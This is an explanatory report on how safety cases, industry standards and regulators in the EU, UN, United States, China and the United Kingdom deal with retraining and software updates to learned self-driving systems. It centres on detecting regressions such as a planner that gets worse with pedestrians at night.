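In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues applied this approach to AV2.0, an end-to-end system from the British company Wayve, where one of them works. A full case under their template has at least 150 parts. They published three sections, on the requirements, the testing staff and the methods used after deployment. In the section on updates, the evidence is that the documented methods for assessing and retesting changes have passed an audit.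 An audit like this can show that a company has a suitable procedure, but not that any particular update was safe. Chen and colleagues also concede that their measures of evidence quality are insufficient for complex evidence.

The old safety case is harder to reuse for an end-to-end system. Engineers may have no separate detector to test, and retraining puts the evidence for every driving behaviour in doubt.

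*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) describes how to start with a general template for the safety argument, adapt it to a vehicle during development, and keep revising it after deployment. Its example is an automated truck that must recognise heavy snowfall, which is outside its ODD, and respond safely. If trucks on the road fail to recognise heavy snow too often, engineers might improve the sensors or restrict where the trucks drive, and then change the argument to match. The example illustrates the process and involves no actual software update.

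**Templates for systems that take instructions.** *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two templates for vision-language-action systems, which can drive according to a passenger's spoken or written instructions: one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and one for arguing that it follows safe ones. Yu and colleagues used them to build part of a safety case for SimLingo, a research system that drives in the CARLA simulator. The templates could be reused after an update, because the car must still refuse dangerous instructions, such as reversing into a pedestrian, but developers would need new tests to show that it does. Yu and colleagues did not update SimLingo, and they leave adapting their method to changing conditions for later work.

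### What the standards require after a change

UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The scope of the third edition (UL, 2023) covers updates, upgrades and data from the field. The standard gives developers long lists of topics to consider in the safety case, but UL explains that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. An independent assessor has to check the case. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by one of the standard's main contributors, says the assessor can be from the developer's own company and mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable.

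ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in road vehicles more generally. It includes periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument and a process for retraining, revalidating, re-approving and redeploying a system. It gives principles for building an argument for each project, because ISO considers the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk.

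ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, is specifically about automated driving. In Chen and colleagues' summary, managing a change includes:

- assessing its impact on safety, performance and compliance
- running regression tests
- verifying and validating the system again
- keeping track of the exact configuration
- updating the safety case and informing the people concerned.

UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 therefore leave developers to decide how much testing is enough and which losses are acceptable. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, suggests running targeted regression tests for minor changes and re-evaluating the system for changes to its core behaviour. This advice is sensible but hard to apply to retraining, because engineers may not know whether a change to the network is minor until they have tested it widely.

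### Can a safety case be made to fit any release?

Critics can object that a company can rewrite its safety case until the new release passes. UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk according to the safety case itself. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this gives the people who write the case considerable latitude. If a retrained detector finds pedestrians in only 93% of frames, engineers could lower the requirement from 95% to 93% and write a new justification.

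Such a revision can be legitimate. If the company also limits the car to 30 km/h, the car can stop in less than half the distance, so a lower detection rate may be enough. The revision is dangerous if engineers decide to release first and look for an argument afterwards. Loba and colleagues cite a warning by Hobbs and colleagues that people who collect evidence before they form the argument tend to build the argument around whatever they have. They link this bias to serious accidents, citing the official review of the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230.

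The main reply is that measurements from the road can prove a claim wrong. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that UL 4600 requires such indicators, each of which is a measurement with a limit, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement goes past the limit, the claim no longer holds and the developer has to respond. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) also use such measurements to revise the estimated risk, with an aircraft that taxis by itself as their example.

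Suppose the car in the pedestrian example also has lidar. An indicator could count people whom the lidar tracks at 40 metres but the camera detector has not confirmed, with a limit of two per 1,000. If the retrained detector always misses the same 3% of people, the count will be about 30 per 1,000. A city fleet could encounter 1,000 pedestrians quickly, whereas detecting even a doubling in pedestrian injuries would take years of driving.

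Indicators also have gaps. The count leaves out any pedestrian whom both sensors miss. Picardi and colleagues note that cars often lack a correct answer to compare with the network's output, and suggest looking for contradictions instead. For example, a detected pedestrian should not vanish between frames, and a 30 mph sign on a British motorway is probably a false detection. Ratiu and colleagues note that published indicators often lack an explanation of how they contribute to safety, and propose further indicators to check that the first ones work as expected.

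A company can also change the limit. Loba and colleagues expect that early in commercial service, some breaches will lead engineers to adjust the assumptions or limits instead of the argument. That can be reasonable if the original limit was a guess. But if the company can raise the limit after every breach, the indicator can't prove the claim wrong. The reply to the critics is convincing only if the company sets the limit before the release and requires someone outside the release team to approve any change.

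Even a firm limit does not protect the people the car encounters before the detector breaches it. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the new detector in shadow mode first, so that a breach shows up before the detector controls a car. They can also set the limit to the deployed detector's miss rate, which makes the indicator a test for regressions.

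## What do regulators require when a learned driving system changes?

In some countries, an authority may have to approve an updated driving system before it reaches the road, while in others the company decides alone. To compare the two approaches, suppose the update in the 10,000-scenario example retrained only the planner and left the cars, sensors, top speed and ODD unchanged. The new planner fails 150 scenarios, compared with 200 for the deployed version, but its failure rate with pedestrians at night has risen from 2.5% to 10%. The company may not have noticed this increase.

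### When an update affects an existing approval

The EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which a government authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Under a 1958 UN agreement, participating countries recognise each other's approvals. An approval covers the vehicle as it was when approved, so a later software change can put the approval in doubt.

*UN Regulation No. 156* has applied since 2021 to road and farm vehicles that permit software updates. The EU later added it to the rules that a new vehicle type must meet, according to the legal references in *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026). An authority first audits the manufacturer's software update management system, meaning its procedures for identifying, checking, recording and delivering updates. The authority then issues a certificate that lasts for up to three years, and can withdraw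 it if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

The authority does not examine every release. For each update, the manufacturer has to work out whether it affects anything the authority approved, including whether:

- the documents behind the approval need changing
- the earlier test results no longer cover the updated vehicle
- a change to the vehicle's functions affects the approval.

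The retrained planner has the same functions as before, and the approval documents probably describe the system's design, not its weights. The old test results are harder to rely on, because they came from a network the car will no longer use. The company could rerun the approval tests and argue that the old results still hold because the new planner passes too. But the tests would not reveal the regression if none of them involved a pedestrian at night.

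If the company concludes that the update affects the approval, it must notify the authority, which can extend the approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval. Otherwise, the company can release the update without asking, but it must still record its assessment and testing and make the records available to the authority. Because the company makes the first judgement, the authority may see an assessment it disagrees with only after the release.

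Software identification numbers help authorities keep track of what they approved. The manufacturer assigns a number to the software behind each approved function, such as steering or automated driving, and must change it when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. Two releases with different weights can therefore have the same number if the company judged that the second did not affect the approval. An inspector who reads the number from a car can tell which approval applies, but not necessarily which network the car is running. The company's own records must identify the exact software versions. A later version of the regulation, the 01 series, makes these numbers mandatory for updates to cars already registered, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

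Regulation 156 also requires that a car be able to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway. This protects against a faulty installation, but not against a planner that installs correctly and then drives worse.

### Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

Regulation 156 governs how a company manages updates, but it does not define safe driving. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved two sets of rules that do more to define it. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval under the 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) is for countries in a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States and China.

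Regulation 185 and GTR 26 take effect in different ways. The United Nations (2026) sent the text of Regulation 185 to governments on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 and take effect the same day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, about a month after the vote. GTR 26 has no such date because it does not bind companies directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin adopting all or part of such a regulation into its own law, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot.

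Both regulations rely more on three other kinds of evidence than on fixed pass/fail tests, according to Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group. The explanation appears in the forum's session reports, published in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

**The safety management system** is how the company organises itself to find and control risks, from design to the end of the vehicle's service. An authority audits it. For the retrained planner, the auditor would check that the company has a procedure for assessing changes and follows it. As with Wayve's audited procedures, passing the audit would not show that this update is safe.

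**The safety case** must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk within its ODD. Under the draft that governments circulated in early 2026, the system must also drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The company supports its claims with simulation, track tests and driving on public roads, and the authority can run its own tests to confirm them. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, reads the requirement for both a management system and a safety case as a way to keep safety claims valid when updates change the system. The company would therefore have to check which claims still hold for its new planner. That check should expose the regression if the safety case had a separate claim about pedestrians at night, but if its only claim covered all scenarios together, the new planner would appear to strengthen the case.

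**In-service monitoring** means the company tracks how its vehicles perform and reports to the authority. It must notify the authority promptly of critical events, report other serious events soon afterwards, and report general trends periodically. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a car industry trade group, notes that the draft's triggers include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. Those two triggers alone would not have required Waymo to report its school-bus violations, since the company linked no collisions to them. The periodic reports might have revealed the violations if Waymo had already recognised the pattern.

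None of this settles whether an authority must review the retrained planner before the company releases it. Regulation 185 has its own rules on approval after production, but the group responsible for it has listed "system updates and thresholds" for its next phase of work, so the boundary between updates that need a new review and those that don't is evidently still undecided. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for the group's draft proposals.

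The separate rules for driver assistance, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), also have sections on software identification and on changes to an approved vehicle. They cover systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised). The Dutch authority RDW also required monthly reporting for that system.

### Can a car learn while it is in service?

The UN rules are written for updates that a manufacturer prepares and then sends out. According to a working paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, safety systems under these regulations do not train themselves in the field. Retraining in a data centre produces a new version, which the company has to verify, validate and assess again before sending it out under Regulation 156. The paper describes industry practice and is not itself a legal ban on learning in service.

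On-vehicle learning would be hard to fit into the existing procedure. Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that takes software to a new version. A car that adjusted its own weights would receive no package, so nothing would prompt the manufacturer to assess the change. Each car would also have a slightly different network, but type approval depends on every car matching the approved type. A manufacturer could perhaps get approval for a system that adapts within fixed limits, such as one that adjusts its following distance between two tested values. The drafting group's next phase includes "software parameter adaptation", which may cover such systems.

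### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

The EU adopted rules before the UN did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows type approval of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area or along a fixed route, and of cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must document a safety management system, show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk whenever its driving system is available, and report data from the road. The regulation has its own software identification number, which works like the ones under Regulation 156.

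Regulators approve vehicle types, and two vehicles are of different types if they differ in essential aspects such as "the system characteristics and design of ADS". Retraining a planner may change how it drives without changing its design. The definition does not mention weights, so a company could argue that a vehicle with the retrained planner is still of the same type, while an authority could argue that the system's characteristics have changed.

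Under the EU's definition, risk is unreasonable if the "overall level of risk for the vehicle occupants and other road users" is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. Because this definition combines the risk to everyone on the road, a planner that has become four times as likely to fail with pedestrians at night could still count as reasonably safe if its total risk remained below that of human drivers. Koopman's rule, which protects each group of road users separately, could forbid such a planner.

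In March 2026 the Commission amended the regulation with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. For most driverless vehicles, the EU's small-series scheme still limits each type to 1,500 new registrations a year. The amendment is a step towards allowing unlimited numbers of self-parking cars, and sets much more specific requirements for them. While parking itself, a car may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or objects in its path. Test scenarios include an object placed behind a curve and another at the foot of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can demand more scenarios.

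A fixed list like this can work as a regression suite. If a retrained parking system no longer stopped for the object on the ramp, it would fail a test that its predecessor had passed. The test only catches this if somebody runs it again, and the new text does not mention any update that would require a retest. It does require a procedure for assessing planned changes to the ODD, such as a new car park layout, but that procedure would not cover a retrained network in an unchanged car park.

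### The United States

No federal authority has to approve the retrained planner before it is used on American roads. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks through enforcement and defect investigations once the vehicles are in use. The standards cover things such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but they do not set a level of driving skill for automated systems. In January 2025, NHTSA wrote that the data, methods and metrics for standards on driving skill "do not yet exist", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation.

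The company can therefore release the planner as soon as its own reviewers agree. If it later determines that the new software has a safety defect, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and then offer a remedy. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall itself. These steps all come after release, so they depend on someone noticing the fault, which took weeks in Waymo's school-bus case.

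The American system can be stricter about a lost safe behaviour than the EU's definition of risk, because a defect is a particular fault that a good overall record does not excuse. Waymo recalled its cars over their behaviour around school buses despite their strong overall safety record. The retrained planner could likewise need a recall for its behaviour near pedestrians at night, even though it has fewer failures in total.

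As of February 2026, federal law left the decision to release with the manufacturer. In letters to NHTSA that month, two organisations disagreed about whether the agency should review safety cases before release. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that NHTSA lacks both the legal authority and the technical resources to do so, and argues that long reviews would delay safer technology. Consumer Reports replies that without an independent assessment, a safety case may be checked only by the people who wrote it.

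NHTSA has chosen guidance for now. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket for public comments on revising its voluntary guidance for automated driving. The final version will also be voluntary. The proposed chapters include safety cases, validation and "post-deployment enhancement", which comes closest to covering updates to driving systems. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, and NHTSA plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter before combining them.

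Companies must report certain crashes. NHTSA has asked to renew this requirement for three years in a lighter form that focuses on the most safety-critical information. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include the miles driven with the system switched on, because a crash count means little without them. To judge an update, NHTSA would also need the miles driven with each software release.

States can go further than the federal government. California requires permits for driverless vehicles, and its 2018 deployment rules required companies to get approval before making a material change to the ODD, such as adding a new type of road. Such a rule applies more directly to where and when a car drives than to the weights it uses. California can also restrict a permit within days, without waiting for a federal recall to finish, as its November 2026 ban on driverless Waymo cars on freeways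 shows.

### China and the United Kingdom

China has the strictest rule about updates. In 2021 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued policy opinions that forbid companies to add or update automated driving functions through software without its approval. Retraining a planner seems to count as such an update, so a company would need approval even if it considered the change minor. For other updates, companies file a record with the ministry, and they must declare changes to safety-related technical parameters in advance. In a 2025 notice, the ministry and the market regulator also barred companies from using over-the-air updates to conceal defects.

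China's national standard for software updates, GB 44496, began to apply to new vehicle types in January 2026, with requirements similar to those of UN Regulation 156. Another mandatory standard, GB 44721, published on 30 July 2026, covers the driving itself. It includes both systems that may ask a person to take over and systems that need no such person. It applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative at the UN said the national rules were based on the draft of GTR 26, with more detailed provisions added.

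Approval in advance lets the ministry catch the night-time regression only if its reviewers ask for results on pedestrians at night or run such tests themselves. A reviewer who sees only that failures fell from 200 to 150 would have good reason to approve the update.

The United Kingdom applies UN Regulation 156 and, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, is adding a requirement that vehicles be authorised as self-driving as well as type-approved. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, and much of the detail on software changes depends on regulations made under the Act.

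The Act requires safety principles that aim for vehicles to drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and it can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. If the retrained planner began to endanger pedestrians at night, the government could suspend the authorisation or, in principle, limit it to daytime. As in the EU, the standard for comparison is a human driver, not the previous release.

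Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer can limit what it pays if the insured person failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. While Parliament was debating the bill, the minister responsible expected nearly all updates to be installed automatically, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

### Who can stop the retrained planner?

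| | Approval before release | Notice | Test evidence | Monitoring afterwards | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and other type-approval countries | Only if the update affects the approval | To the authority if it does; otherwise the company keeps records | The company's tests; the authority can ask for more | The company reports to the authority | The authority can refuse to extend the approval, or withdraw it |
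| United States | None at federal level; California's permit rules cover changes to the ODD | None at federal level before release; safety defects within five working days | The company decides | Crash reports and defect investigations | NHTSA can order a recall; California can restrict or suspend a permit |
| China | Required for updates to automated driving functions | To the ministry, before release | Set by national standards and the ministry | Defect reports and recalls | The ministry can refuse approval; the market regulator can order a recall |
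| United Kingdom, once the 2024 Act is fully in force | Type approval as in the first row, plus authorisation as self-driving | Depends on the authorisation requirements | Evidence against the national safety principles | The government monitors performance | The government can suspend or withdraw authorisation |

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how much earlier behaviour an update may lose. They set no maximum negative flip rate, do not list driving behaviours that every update must keep, and do not require a statistical comparison with the deployed version. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of GTR 26, notes that the draft relies on the safety case instead of a single performance figure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance for both UN regulations similarly uses the competent and careful driver as a general comparison.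 Manufacturers are asked to explain how they apply it, and no method is presumed to be better than another.

A note to the technical requirements of the EU's 2022 regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an indicative level for bringing a driverless vehicle to market. Manufacturers may use other measures. At an average of 25 mph, that level is one death per 250 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a release meets it, a fleet would have to drive about 750 million miles without a death. At four million miles a week, that would take more than three and a half years.

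A version can meet or miss this figure regardless of how safe the previous version was. If the deployed version caused one death in 40 million hours and the update one in 20 million, both would meet the figure, even though the update had doubled the risk. To test for regressions, a regulator would have to replace the figure with the deployed version's own rate, and would then face the same shortage of miles as the company.

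## Why is there no agreed way to show that an update is safe?

Regulators, companies and safety researchers mostly agree that a developer updating a driving system needs a managed process for changes, a safety case, and monitoring once the new version is on the road. They disagree about which changes need fresh approval, which losses of earlier behaviour are acceptable, and what evidence counts. The retrained planner in the 10,000-scenario example fails less often overall than the old one, but four times as often with pedestrians at night. Even if a company passed every audit, revised its safety case and monitored its cars closely, people could still disagree about whether it should have released that planner.

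### What the UN left for its second phase

The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved Regulation 185 and GTR 26 in June 2026 without settling how to treat updates. A list of future work from May, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, included "system updates and thresholds", where a threshold is presumably the size of change at which an authority must review the system again. Updates were still on the list in July (UNECE's *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond*) and in September. The September list also includes end-to-end systems and "software parameter adaptation", which may cover cars that adjust their own settings within fixed limits.

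A new drafting group is due to meet for the first time on 7 December 2026. It plans at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 185 will have taken about a year to go from a circulated draft to a rule in force. At that pace, a threshold that appeared only in the final drafts might not apply until about 2030. The group decides by consensus, so a few determined countries could delay the threshold further.

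### Approve the change or audit the company?

The strictest position is that any change to the software invalidates the evidence gathered before it. In a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, Chambers (2016) argued that once a company edits a single line of safety software, it can no longer rely on the equipment's earlier record in service.

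Others would reassess only significant changes. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, which the UN forum adopted as guidance in June 2024, recommends that AI software updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. The British government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles summary of responses and next steps* reports that some consultation respondents wanted the national safety principles to cover software updates and re-authorisation after major changes.

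OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers, urged the forum to endorse the 2024 guidance. A year earlier, it had presented *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), written with the European suppliers' association CLEPA. OICA argued then that the existing UN regulations still worked for machine learning as the industry was using it. France's representative welcomed the paper's principle that companies should validate software and then freeze it. The International Telecommunication Union's representative went further and advised regulators to consider a general ban on systems learning while in service.

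The difficulty is deciding which changes are significant. The retrained planner performs the same functions as before, so the company could argue that it has not modified any of them. An authority could reply that quadrupling the failure rate with pedestrians at night is a significant change to how the car drives.

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation, warns in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that AI software may rewrite itself after certification, so the certificate would no longer describe the system in use. This problem applies to software that learns on the vehicle, and freezing the weights between releases avoids it. But the Forum also warns that changed AI software can interact unexpectedly with other certified parts, which freezing does not prevent. In Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, new predictions unexpectedly triggered an older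 rule.

Renewed approval does not guarantee that an update is safe either. *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on combining rapid software development with safety, cites an aircraft maker that put speed and competitiveness ahead of thorough safety work when it modified an existing model, which led to deaths and a worldwide grounding. The description fits the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators had certified before the crashes. The case is a reason to examine changes to approved products carefully, but it also shows that regulators can approve a dangerous change.

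In October 2026 the Netherlands presented the UN's informal group on AI with a different approach. Companies would have an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring, in addition to the systems they already need for safety, cyber security and software updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the aim is to regulate AI through how a company is organised, without requiring AI tests specific to each product or re-approval of model updates.

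Authorities would struggle to examine every version of a model, because a company may retrain its models many times a year and, as ITF notes, the necessary skills are concentrated in the private sector. Checking the company's procedure is more practical, but a company can follow a sound procedure and still release a bad update, and authorities may not know how to judge the procedure. In UNECE's *AI* (2025), a proposal to set up the informal group, Britain and Germany warned that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI. A year later, Sweden's representative said that regulators still needed to clarify how authorities should assess it.

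A process can also deteriorate after the audit. UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the same group, lists "process drift" as a risk, and Britain has proposed adding ineffective management of changes to AI to the list, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The Netherlands relies on more than an audit when it first approves a system. According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, the Dutch authority RDW assesses end-to-end driver assistance through an audit of the whole organisation, a driving exam, track tests and validation on public roads. Such systems need exemptions from some existing rules, and the work after approval includes assessing how software updates affect those exemptions. The Dutch proposal and the 2024 guidance are compatible if a company's process can reliably identify updates that significantly change certified functions. Someone still has to define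 "significantly" and check that the company applies the definition honestly.

### Judging by results on the road

Some people would put more weight on what happens after release. techUK, a British technology trade association, argues that monitoring should rely on objective outcomes such as collisions and injuries, interpreted in the context of each vehicle's ODD. Regulators want to prevent these harms, and the outcomes are harder to dispute than a company's own safety indicators. But injuries accumulate too slowly to show whether one release is worse than the last, and collision counts would have missed Waymo's school-bus fault.

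The European Commission wants to add earlier warnings. Its October 2026 proposals for the second phase, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, include:

- safety indicators that can warn of danger before a crash
- measurable criteria for classifying incidents
- an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet
- confidentiality rules for sharing monitoring data
- a direct link from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval.

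The last item could be a compromise on re-approval. An authority would not have to examine every retrained model in advance, but it would reopen the approval if results on the road were bad. The recovery plan matters especially for updates, because a faulty release can reach every car.

The Commission also presented research on possible indicators, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of human driving. Someone using only the distance to the vehicle ahead could tell a random crash from a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Using time to collision, which estimates how soon two vehicles would hit each other at their present speeds, they would be right about 83% of the time.

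This is weaker support for judging updates than it may seem. Cars are usually close together just before they collide, so distance should distinguish many crashes from normal driving, but that does not show that a release that follows other cars slightly more closely will crash more often. To test that, researchers would need to compare the indicators with later crash rates across many software releases, and only the companies have the data.

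The ITF recommends that authorities require reports of safety-relevant incidents, along with the distance driven and the conditions. It says near misses may also be relevant. To compare versions, an authority would also need to know which version each car was running.

### Relying on a part that does not learn

Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, describe driving systems based on machine learning as brittle and hard to inspect. Among other strategies, they suggest a safety monitor that runs while the car drives and is built as conventional software to a high safety standard. Engineers could retrain the planner without rewriting the monitor, so much of the safety evidence for the monitor would remain valid. The monitor would still have the limits of any fixed safety layer.

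A more limited measure is to isolate programs from one another. Nouri and colleagues describe proposals for partitions that keep ordinary software from disrupting safety-related software on the same processor, so that a faulty update to the entertainment system can't stop the brakes from working. Partitions offer little protection against a retrained planner, which is itself safety-related and can make bad decisions even when its software runs correctly.

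Few researchers would rely on a single kind of evidence. Koopman and Widen, for example, want compliance with industry standards as well as limits on risk. Much of the practical dispute is about whether one check can replace another, such as whether a good audit or close monitoring can replace a new approval.

### How the UN's AI group has handled forgetting

In March 2025 the UN forum agreed to set up its informal group on AI, whose main task is to write a reference document on the uses and risks of AI in vehicle safety systems. In June 2026 Canada proposed adding "regression or catastrophic forgetting" to the risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An earlier draft had said that existing rules may need evaluation because of the way AI systems are tested and updated.

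Members disagree about how far the document should go. Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements, including defined test criteria and thresholds, and repeated evaluation over the vehicle's lifetime. OICA and CLEPA wanted a table of risk-management practices to list only the names and titles of standards. AAPC, which represents American carmakers, asked for neutral statements of fact that would not pre-empt regulation. The United States marked parts of the draft as outside the group's mandate, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

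The drafting instructions now favour the more cautious side. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they tell contributors to keep the risk-management section conceptual and avoid prescriptive guidance. The group is due to submit the document formally in June 2027. The document may help authorities and companies use the same terms, but it is unlikely to set a limit on regressions under those instructions.

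### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

**Limits of the science** are the explanation with the most evidence. Road tests need too many miles, scenario tests cover only part of driving, and proofs work only for small networks or narrow properties. Nouri and colleagues write that a safety argument should ideally let developers make minor updates without repeating most of the tests, but that this is impossible without suitable methods. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 expert seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues write that machine learning is widely accepted to disrupt established safety engineering.

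Even if people knew exactly which failures an update fixes and which it introduces, they could still disagree about whether it is acceptable, because that depends on how much weight they give to the people it puts at greater risk.

**Different legal systems** also make agreement harder, as the UN discussions show. A rule about when to renew an approval has little meaning in the United States, where no federal authority approves the system. Canada's representative objected in 2023 that the industry's position paper considered only the agreement used by type-approval countries. The AI group's drafters now have to use language that suits both systems, which favours general principles over a specific procedure.

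**Different system designs** are a well-documented obstacle to common tests. Gouweleeuw and Mostert explain that end-to-end systems may not fit rules with specific limits, and that traditional repeatable tests suit them poorly. Japan raised similar concerns in October 2026, including that investigators can see little of an end-to-end system's decisions and may struggle to reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. It proposed that regulators first identify the main problems, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments.

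But the same method of comparing behaviour can work for different designs. Engineers can run the old and new versions of a system through the same closed-loop scenarios and count those that the old version passed but the new one fails, whether the system has one network or twenty. The new UN group's mandate also calls for performance-based, technology-neutral rules.

**The lack of a shared set of test scenarios** is a plausible cause, and regulators are working on it. The UN's priorities for 2027 include provisions for exchanging information about scenarios. Developers could tune their systems to a fixed public set, so ITF recommends that authorities keep updating the scenarios and randomise them. An authority could still compare an update fairly with the deployed version by running both on the same new scenarios, if the company kept the old version available.

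**Secret test data** make outside checks harder. A paper from Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency considers approving a driving system separately from the car it goes into, and warns that information could be withheld. The Commission's proposed confidentiality rules suggest that secrecy is a concern in monitoring too. Secrecy may have prevented agreement on a method, but this is conjecture, and companies and authorities could agree on a test and a limit without publishing anyone's results.

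**The cost of slower releases** matters to the industry, but no published figures show how much it has influenced the negotiations. In its *Position Paper on artificial intelligence*, which seems to predate the EU's AI Act, the suppliers' association CLEPA argues that requirements should be proportionate to risk and should not hinder innovation unnecessarily. It points out that type approval already imposes strict checks before sale. In their *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026), the trade associations OICA, CLCCR and CLEPA oppose a proposal for one authority to issue both a vehicle's type approval and its maker's certificates for cyber security and software updates. They expect it to lead to the same management system being approved several times.

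Delaying an update can also reduce safety. Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix within three weeks of approving it. If an authority had needed three months to approve the fix first, cars could have kept driving with the fault for much longer, unless Waymo had returned to an older release or suspended service. But the authority would also have had a chance to stop the August release that caused the fault. Whether advance approval would have helped overall depends on whether its tests included a school bus and ran long enough to show the car pulling away. A faster procedure for urgent fixes could reduce the delay, though rushed fixes can also cause regressions.

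**Liability** is a documented concern, but its effect on this dispute is mostly conjecture. The British paper warns of unclear legal responsibility if a supplier gets its own approval for a driving system. The three trade associations say the legal consequences of challenging a management-system certificate are unresolved. A company might also resist a common limit on regressions because a victim's lawyers could use a breach as evidence, though a company that stayed within the limit could use that in its defence. None of the trade associations' papers discussed here gives this legal risk as a reason for opposing a limit.

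### Have industry bodies published a common method?

Industry bodies have published common frameworks for managing updates and building safety cases, but the ones considered here do not set a shared test for regressions. In June 2026 the British Standards Institution and ISO suggested to the UN's AI group that a future standard, ISO 8800, which they dated 2029, could become the common framework for AI in road vehicles. It would connect general AI standards with the car industry's needs and help companies present traceable evidence. The existing version, ISO/PAS 8800, leaves each project to set its own acceptable level of risk.

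Nouri and colleagues also examined the voluntary safety reports that 28 companies made available through NHTSA. The trucking company Torc describes how it expands its ODD in stages, but not how each expansion affects its safety requirements. Ike, another self-driving truck developer, recommends analysing failures in the update process, such as an incomplete installation or the wrong version. Such analysis helps a company install the intended release, but does not show whether that release drives worse than the one it replaces.
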